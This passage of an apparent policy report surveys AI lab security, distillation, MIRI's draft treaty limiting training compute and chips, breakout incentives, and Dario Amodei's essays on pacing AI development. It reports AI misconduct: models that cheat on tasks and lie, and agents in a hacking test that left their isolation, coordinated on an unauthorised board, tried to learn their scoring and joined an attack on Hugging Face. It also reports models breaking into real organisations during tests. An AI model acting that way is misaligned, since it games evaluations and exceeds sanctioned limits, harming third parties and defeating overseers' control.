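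A model that customers use over the internet is hard to isolate. SL4 relies partly on a model, which can fill terabytes, being far larger than its answers. If hardware let only 10 kilobytes a second leave a data centre, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than three years. But the same limit would allow only about 2,500 tokens a second, far too few for a popular chatbot. The experts argued about whether a company could set a useful limit without harming its service. A laboratory could set a much lower limit for a model used only for its own research.

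### Weights, methods and answers

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model immediately, without paying to train it. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and the original owner may have many more of them, enough to run more copies or let each one work longer on a problem.

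A stolen training method can improve every later model, but the thief has to supply the chips, data and engineers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer two years behind would need eight times as much compute for the same result, and could close this gap by stealing the missing methods.

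Methods are also harder to protect than weights. They exist in code, documents and people's heads, and some take only a few sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to methods with the help of 20 experts. They recommend compartmentalisation, meaning people learn only what they need for their own work. At the two highest levels, laboratories might have to move research into isolated facilities, vet staff as the government does, and restrict travel, remote work and conversation. These rules would probably slow research more than protecting the weights would, because they affect so much of researchers' daily work.

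Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do the same to a stronger model without breaking in, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. The competitor can acquire some of the stronger model's abilities this way without getting its weights. Even perfect protection of the weights wouldn't prevent this, because customers are supposed to receive the answers. A laboratory can limit the number of questions from each account, but a competitor may open thousands of accounts. Keeping the best model private prevents competitors from distilling it, but the laboratory loses the income from selling access.

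### Gladstone AI's investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most alarming public account of the laboratories' security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security. They spent 12 months investigating how the United States could run a superintelligence project, and interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers, who looked for ways to attack it.

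The soldiers found that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. Blocking the cheapest versions of the attack would be simple and inexpensive. Harris and Harris also describe weaknesses in the parts and software that data centres buy. One Taiwanese company, for example, makes about 70% of the small chips that monitor servers and keep working when the servers are off.

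Harris and Harris found a culture inside the laboratories that put speed ahead of security. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable model weights and copy them unnoticed. He said managers had left the flaws unfixed for months, and he didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since. Harris and Harris also warn that the Chinese government pressures researchers through relatives in China. But Chinese nationals make up a large share of the staff at American laboratories, so a project that excluded them would lose much of its talent.

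Harris and Harris conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Some cases of espionage are documented, including that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese companies. The broader claim relies mostly on unnamed sources, some of them security specialists whose job is to look for threats. Harris and Harris also blacked out many technical details to avoid helping attackers, which makes the claims hard to check. They offer stronger evidence that thieves could get in than that thieves have already taken the best models.

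### Why a government project would take years to secure

A government project would at first depend on the same staff, suppliers and buildings as the private laboratories, so putting officials in charge wouldn't make it secure. Harris and Harris think superintelligence would almost certainly need SL5. A security expert who often works with the laboratories told them that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment".

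SL5 would probably require new data centres. Spies can sometimes reconstruct information from the electromagnetic signals, sounds or vibrations that computers give off, so builders have to plan from the start to shield equipment and place it far from outer walls. A large data centre can take well over a year to build. The chips would also need new designs, and companies were already finalising the ones they would use in 2026.

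Replacing Chinese parts could take longer still. Power equipment such as transformers often contains Chinese components, and Harris and Harris argue that inspecting them on arrival isn't enough when the attacker controls much of the supply chain. Electricity is another source of delay, as new gas plants were taking five to seven years to complete, although energy specialists thought builders could finish in just over two without permit and supply delays.

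A two-year government security programme begun when the investigation came out in April 2025 would have finished in spring 2027, the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. Waiting for proof that superintelligence is close would therefore leave too little time to secure the project, but starting early would mean spending heavily on a forecast that might be wrong.

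Harris and Harris recommend protecting the research first and speeding it up afterwards. They argue that the United States has no real lead until the laboratories are secure, because faster American progress could help China as much as America. This is an argument against racing that puts speed first, though they still want the United States to stay ahead. They also want it to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the start, partly because they don't believe defence alone can work. For example, an attacker who couldn't steal from a secure data centre could disable it and force researchers to move to a less secure one.

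### Security and extraction in 2026

A laboratory's stated security level is a claim about which attackers it can resist. By 2024, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies linking their models' abilities to the protection the models would need, but RAND noted that year that these policies didn't yet contain concrete plans for security measures. RAND's own lists of measures are guidance for security teams, not a certification scheme, so a company that names a level hasn't necessarily passed an outside test.

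There was some progress by 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought most leading developers might already be taking the basic measures that protect methods at the first two levels. For the highest level, SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposed a first set of requirements for data centres, designed to let researchers work as productively as possible. The draft gives builders a target, but doesn't show that any laboratory has reached SL5.

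In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They mainly studied why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, but also looked at possible unauthorised distillation, according to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

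The committees found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Their chairmen write that federal investigations caught major Chinese developers using intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American systems. The committees also drew on a September advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. The committees name Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as the targets of document requests. Those documents are likely to reveal more about why businesses choose Chinese models than about how Chinese developers trained them.

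Showing that extraction happens is easier than measuring how much it contributes. Harris and Harris write that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its training more than ten times as efficient with three techniques that it published. If that is right, blocking every fraudulent account would still leave China with strong developers.

The use of fraudulent accounts also raises a question about the claim that China has penetrated every American laboratory. A company that already had the weights of the best American models would have little reason to collect their answers through thousands of questions. Chinese spies might have stolen weights without sharing them with commercial developers, or stolen only methods. But collecting answers on this scale suggests that at least some Chinese developers don't have the weights of the models they are trying to imitate.

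Preventing theft can't preserve a lead that a rival can close in other ways. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release. Zhipu published the new model's weights, so users could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A pacing plan that counted on keeping such abilities from others for a year would have failed, whether Zhipu acquired them through extraction, its own research or both.

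The committees recommend sharing more information about threats, strengthening defences and penalising those who extract abilities illegally. They also want an American alternative to China's cheap open-weight models. Nobody would need to steal models whose weights American developers had published. Publishing weights might reduce dependence on China, but it would also make a later halt harder to enforce if the models were powerful enough.

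### What secrecy costs

Security measures against spies can also block the people who are supposed to supervise a laboratory. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some companies already use their policy staff to filter what the government learns. In a secret national project, a few people might control superintelligence while hiding the information others would need to challenge them. Harris and Harris therefore recommend protecting whistleblowers and putting overseers in direct contact with researchers.

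Protecting a model's weights conflicts less with openness than protecting the methods used to build it. Outside experts can review a laboratory's safety tests without taking a copy of its model, and Kokotajlo's proposal to publish "everything but the model weights" is compatible with strict protection of the weights, though not of the methods. Compartmentalisation could even prevent a laboratory's own staff from noticing a danger, if each of them saw only one part of the system. A country trying to keep its lead has good reason to accept these drawbacks. Countries trying to slow down together have more reason to publish their methods, because each needs to know what the others are doing.

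Secrecy can also frighten a rival. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much electricity to hide. China would therefore know that the project existed without knowing what it was for. In the deterrence game from the section on *Superintelligence Strategy*, a rival confident that sabotage would work had reason to attack once it thought a bid for dominance was more than 10% likely. If sealing the laboratories raised the rival's estimate of that likelihood from 5% to 15%, it could provoke an attack on the project. American sabotage of Chinese AI projects would make it even harder for China to believe that the project was innocent. Harris and Harris accept that their plan could lead to escalation, but argue that private companies racing to superintelligence would create the same danger.

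Better chips might ease this conflict. Harris and Harris want the government to develop tamper-proof monitoring that would let countries check each other's use of AI chips without having to trust each other. They thought in April 2025 that this technology was still years away, and none of the national security professionals they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously.

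## An international halt derived from short timelines

Better security wouldn't make a race safe if the winner lost control of what it had built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects the winner to lose control, so it wants an international halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the case for one in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). That November, four of their colleagues published a draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an earlier draft of a treaty limiting computing power.

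### Why MIRI thinks nobody would win

The argument starts from the forecast that superintelligence may be near. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. They think automated research could then produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Nobody yet knows how to give such a system the aims its developers intend, so developers in any country would lose control of it. It would plausibly kill everyone, either to stop people from building a rival AI or as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. If all this is right, no country would gain by building superintelligence first.

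Most of the dispute is about alignment. An automated training process sets an AI's weights, which can number in the trillions. Nobody can fully explain from these weights why the AI made a choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues infer that developers who can't solve these problems won't be ready for harder ones, which may appear only when an AI is too powerful for people to recover from a mistake. The evidence shows that current training is unreliable, but not that a better method is out of reach or that a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would kill everyone.

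MIRI's *The Problem* calls extinction the default outcome unless governments intervene, but the case for the treaty doesn't require that much confidence. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries act against risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. More people can accept this version of the argument, but it no longer shows that nobody would win a race. A government that put the risk at 10% would expect a 90% chance of surviving, and perhaps a large lead over its rivals.

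### What the short timeline contributes

MIRI wants to delay superintelligence "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary". A short timeline supports only the "as soon as we can" part. If superintelligence might arrive in 2028, governments that want to prevent it have to start now. The reason to prevent it is the claim that superintelligence built with today's methods would be misaligned. If someone found a safe training method tomorrow, misalignment would no longer be a reason for a halt, even if superintelligence were still forecast for 2028. If superintelligence were 50 years away, building it with today's methods would be just as dangerous, but governments could fund alignment research and wait before banning anything.

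When superintelligence arrives affects how likely researchers are to solve alignment in time. If they need another 15 years, they would finish before 2050 but long after 2028. But someone who thinks a few months of concentrated work might be enough can accept the 2028 forecast and still support Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and use part of it for safety work.

Some of MIRI's reasons for acting early do not depend on short timelines. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Chips also keep spreading, and governments may start to build secret data centres. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore separates the halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would make a halt possible. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* adds that the switch could help with smaller AI accidents. Someone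 who expects superintelligence in 2045 could support building the switch now without yet wanting a halt.

A halt would have to cover the whole world. Aaron Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher argued that letting American companies race ahead of China would gain only a couple of months.

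### The Statement on Superintelligence

A much shorter proposal has attracted far more support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry all signed (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

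MIRI's conditions for ending a halt require more from scientists than the Statement's do, and they give the public no separate say. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the halt until alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The Statement, by contrast, would let the public refuse superintelligence even if scientists considered it safe, for example because people didn't want machines to take their jobs.

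The Statement specifies no training limits, inspectors or penalties, which helps explain how such different people could sign it. Their signatures show wide support for the goal, but give little indication of whether they would accept the methods in MIRI's treaty.

### The training and chip limits

Under the draft treaty, members would promise not to develop superintelligence or allow anyone under their authority to do so. They would also promise to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would have to act before an AI demonstrated that ability, so they would treat any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

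An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto those changes. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a limit for 30 days without waiting for the council.

The main limits count operations, the single arithmetic steps in a training run, and chips, measured against Nvidia's H100.

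| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training below these bans | More than 10²² operations | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

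Scher and colleagues call these numbers their best guesses. The cap on new models is below what some developers were already using. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the cap. People could keep using these models, partly because nobody can recall published weights, but the separate limit on further training would prevent large improvements.

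Anyone planning a training run in the monitored range would have to show inspectors the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could stop it if the model began to show worrying abilities. The body could also exempt projects it considered safe, such as medical systems or self-driving cars, even if they exceeded the cap.

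The chip limit makes the training limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. A cluster of that size could reach the monitored training range in about a week but would need two years to reach the cap. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to move all larger clusters into declared facilities and register the chips' locations, types and quantities. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run existing AI services.

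Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and production would stop wherever they couldn't. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members. The council could also limit annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the treaty and race ahead.

### Why the draft also restricts research

The cap would weaken as algorithms improved, and Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of threefold a year. At that rate, after *n* years a training run at the cap can achieve what would originally have taken

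10²⁴ × 3ⁿ operations.

After three years this is 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about as much as OpenAI is estimated to have used to train GPT-4. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) names GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The limit on unregistered chips would erode in the same way. To keep the same level of AI out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. After four years it would be a fifth of an H100, about the computing power of an ordinary personal computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's home computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would.

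The draft therefore restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into methods for training across many small sites, which would make illegal projects harder to find. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research, but they could continue working on applications such as drug discovery that don't make AI more capable in general.

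Even an imperfect ban could make the treaty last longer. If it slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, then after three years the cap would permit the equivalent of 2.2 times as much computation as at the start, compared with 27 times without the ban.

Each country would have an agency to enforce these rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers might discover a different way to build AI.

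### The breakout objection

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for such a treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments would take the dangers of superintelligence seriously only once they understood how powerful it was. By then they would also understand that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and race ahead, and would fear that others were about to do the same.

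He explains the problem by comparing partial nuclear disarmament with near-total disarmament. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts but still had thousands of warheads each. If one had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it, and a smaller country with a few bombs couldn't have overpowered either of them. If both had cut their arsenals to nearly zero, a cheater could have gained overwhelming superiority with a crash programme or a hundred secret warheads.

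Disarmament can also fail when technology is changing quickly, and Aschenbrenner cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. If a lead of a few months in AGI would be decisive, a halt would resemble an agreement to have almost no nuclear weapons, because one secret project could give a cheater an overwhelming advantage.

Scher and colleagues cite the same naval treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have. They caution that a precedent shows that governments can adopt a rule, not that the rule will work.

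A government that openly broke MIRI's draft agreement could do so fairly quickly, because the draft leaves the chips in place. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's cap on training compute in less than three hours, and could complete a training run 1,000 times as large in about four months. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They rely instead on other governments to notice a breakout and stop it.

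### Finding chips and checking how people use them

One reply to Aschenbrenner is that a large project would be hard to hide. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to their production. Running 100,000 H100s takes about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, so satellites can detect a data centre that size by its power lines, cooling equipment and heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also find clusters of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

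Their timetable for finding chips puts clusters of more than 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth day and more than 100 by the hundredth. Finding every cluster of more than 16 would take about two years, much longer than the 120 days the treaty allows.

Smuggling has made the search harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. If the Chinese government hid 5,000 of these at one site, it could reach the treaty's cap in just over two days and match the computation used to train GPT-4 in about two months, but a run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than six years. Inspectors would therefore have a much better chance of preventing the largest secret training runs than of enforcing the cap itself.

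They would also need to know what the registered chips were doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared work to check that an operator had described it honestly. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than using it to answer questions. Slow cables could therefore let an operator run a chatbot but prevent it from training a new one.

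Better chips could eventually do some of this checking. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a government cheating in secret. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress towards such controls. Replacing chips would add time, though the team thought engineers could modify existing chips in a year or two. Until then, inspectors would have to be at the data centres or make sure the chips stayed off.

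Researchers are also looking for ways to combine imperfect methods. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification for rules on large AI projects. Six independent checks that each had only a 40% chance of catching a secret project would together have about a 95% chance of catching it. That chance would be lower if the same trick, such as moving the whole project to a hidden site, could defeat several checks.

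By late 2026 AI systems were doing more of the research themselves, which made verification harder. The draft concentrates on training partly because, in August 2025, it wasn't obvious that running existing systems could advance superintelligence much. METR's later finding that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic weakens that assumption. A government could now respect the cap on training while using thousands of existing AI systems to search for better algorithms. To detect this, inspectors would have to know what those systems were working on, which is much more intrusive than knowing whether they were being trained.

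Whistleblowers might reveal what the instruments missed, so members would have to protect them and offer asylum to them and their families. A member could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve these inspections by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own site. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own spies and satellites as well, and the draft forbids members from interfering with lawful monitoring of this kind.

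### Would a country want to break out?

MIRI's other reply is that a government that expects to lose control of superintelligence has no reason to build it. How strong this reply is depends on how sure the government is. In the deterrence game from the section on *Superintelligence Strategy*, dominating the rival was worth 100, while losing control or being dominated was worth −100. If *p* is the probability of losing control, a breakout that nobody stops is worth

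100 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 100 − 200*p*.

Suppose a government values domination at 100, extinction at −100 and holding back at 0. If it put the risk of extinction from a breakout at 95%, the breakout would be worth −90 and it would hold back. At 10%, the breakout would be worth 80. A government that considered extinction ten times as bad as domination was good would hold back at any risk above about 9%. Leaders who find the risk alarming may therefore still attempt a breakout unless they believe the danger outweighs the gain from domination.

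Fear of the rival could lead even a very pessimistic government to break out. If it were certain that its rival was about to do so, it would expect a payoff of −100 from waiting, whether or not the rival kept control. It would do slightly better by breaking out itself, even with a 95% chance of disaster. MIRI's two replies therefore depend on each other, because a government that expects to lose control will hold back only if inspections convince it that others are holding back too.

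The temptation to break the agreement could also grow as the halt succeeded. The halt is meant to give researchers time to solve alignment, but each advance would make superintelligence look safer to build. A government whose scientists believed they had a solution might start building superintelligence before the rest of the world agreed that the solution worked. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

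Some people think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. A comment on *New report*, the forum post announcing the draft, describes the same disagreement between supporters of a halt and people who want to continue slowly under tight control. A government persuaded that AI could solve alignment would see less reason to wait decades.

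### Enforcement, war and surveillance

If a country tried to build superintelligence, other members would normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, any member could take "Protective Actions", which could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. It would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. It couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack.

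A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and others could still attack it if it began to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The draft treaty has the same last resort as deterrence by sabotage, but it sets clearer limits and provides for inspections first. Abecassis, who helped write it, had criticised deterrence by sabotage for waiting until AI was doing the research. The treaty allows governments to act much earlier, over illegal training or undeclared chips. Acting earlier would make them more likely to stop a project in time, but they might also threaten force over work still far from superintelligence.

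The danger is greatest between the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, the council would review whether the attack had been necessary, but it could reach a decision only if both countries agreed. China would have promised to tolerate a justified attack, but it could deny that this one was justified.

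MIRI argues that governments that understood the threat might attack even without a treaty, and that the treaty would give them alternatives. This is a good reply if fear of superintelligence would otherwise lead to war. But if the rival governments wouldn't have gone to war over AI, a treaty that authorised attacks could make war more likely.

The rules could also give governments oppressive powers at home. Officials would track researchers, restrict what they published and inspect private data centres. The draft bases its research secrecy on the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone discovers it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that law violates freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating deliberate work on superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

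They recommend narrow powers, international oversight and transparency to prevent abuse, although the results of the technical body's model tests would normally remain secret. They also argue that the current path is more dangerous for freedom, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This argument could persuade someone who thinks developers will solve alignment, but it would be less persuasive to someone who accepts MIRI's main argument and expects those people to lose control too. That person still has to decide how much surveillance to accept to prevent extinction.

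Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once, so they suggest starting with a promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. In 2026, American and Chinese officials began talks on some of the easier steps. After those steps, the two countries would negotiate binding limits and jointly test ways of verifying them. This approach would give them time to build trust, but if superintelligence is only a year or two away, someone might build it before they reach the binding limits.

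## Dario Amodei's essays: from keeping a lead to pacing the frontier

MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares some of MIRI's fear of losing control of AI, but he also fears what China would do with a lead. In 2024 he wanted democracies to get ahead and bargain from strength. By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down, though he still rejected a halt.

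### Bargaining from a lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described a future in which people had dealt with the dangers of AI and were using it to cure diseases and reduce poverty. He suggested that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped its rivals, increasingly isolated, would eventually accept the same bargain.

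This is close to the deal Aschenbrenner had proposed four months earlier, although Amodei didn't call for a government project. Both plans fail if the leader can't control its own AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, raised this objection within days. He argued that companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so everyone would lose no matter who won the race. Amodei doesn't address this objection in his essay because he had set the dangers aside to describe a good outcome.

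In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with some of the best American ones, and some people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago" (quoted in ChinaTalk). He thought the model's low cost was roughly in line with existing trends, and that companies would spend any savings on training smarter models. He expected that building AI better than almost everyone at almost everything would still require millions of chips, and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI; otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while.

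Amodei added that AI systems might eventually help build smarter ones, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He gave this feedback loop as a reason to be ahead, but twenty months later it was one of his two reasons for slowing down.

### Little room to slow down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) turned in January to the dangers he had set aside. He discussed misalignment first, then small groups using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, then governments or other powerful actors using it to establish totalitarian rule, and then two further risks. The order isn't a ranking, since *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* reports that biological weapons worried him most, although they come second.

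His remedies involved little slowing down. He wanted developers to train models on a "constitution", a set of values and principles, and to monitor the models and publish what they found. He wanted lawmakers to start by requiring companies to be transparent, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He thought that if some developers held back, others would go ahead anyway. But if export controls delayed China for a few years, he thought democracies could use part of that delay to build AI more carefully. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries more than Amodei about losing control of AI, read the essay as essentially a commitment to racing.

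Amodei had already written, in a passage quoted by Lockwood, that the feedback loop in AI research "may be only 1–2 years away" from one generation of AI building the next by itself. Expecting this so soon had therefore not been enough to persuade him to slow down.

In June he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares governments to a wise but slow tree that takes a day to say hello. He still described cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies, protected from autocracies by export controls and secure supply chains. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

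### A letter and an attack

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026) to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

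That month's attack on Hugging Face made an immediate slowdown easier to argue for. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's investigation in August found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had been training models with access to a shared message board for months and noticed only after the attack.

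At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that people had set up incorrectly.

The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that large groups of agents can ignore the limits of their task and that a leading company can fail to notice. It is weaker evidence that agents would try to seize power, because these agents were already taking a hacking test and seem to have been looking for information about their scores.

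### Three steps and an extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked companies to increase AI capabilities more slowly. They would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had done so.

His first reason was that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but more code doesn't mean an equal increase in research progress. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, which supports Amodei's claim of a speed-up but suggests a much smaller one than the figure for code.

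His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based this worry on the pace of recent progress and did not present it as a calculated forecast.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

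1. Every leading AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it permanently. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and most of the access that its own risk staff have. They would examine training methods as well as finished models, report incidents, and check whether the company kept its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Competitors that agree to hold back could break antitrust law, so this step would need government support.
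3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Embedded evaluators don't slow a company down, but competitors would be more willing to slow down if someone could confirm that everyone else was doing the same.

Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Developers would use the time to improve alignment, study what happens inside models, test them more thoroughly and run their own operations more carefully.

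### The limit set by China

Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Days earlier, Bessent had said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Amodei expected Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If they kept control of their AI anyway, he thought China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that he therefore argued democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

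To protect the American lead, Amodei wanted to keep the restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. He also wanted better protection against the theft of model weights and unauthorised distillation. He thought a wider lead over the next three to five years would give the US and China more room to negotiate limits, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They could start by banning AI help with biological weapons and requiring tests before companies release powerful models. Later they might agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. He considered a full global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

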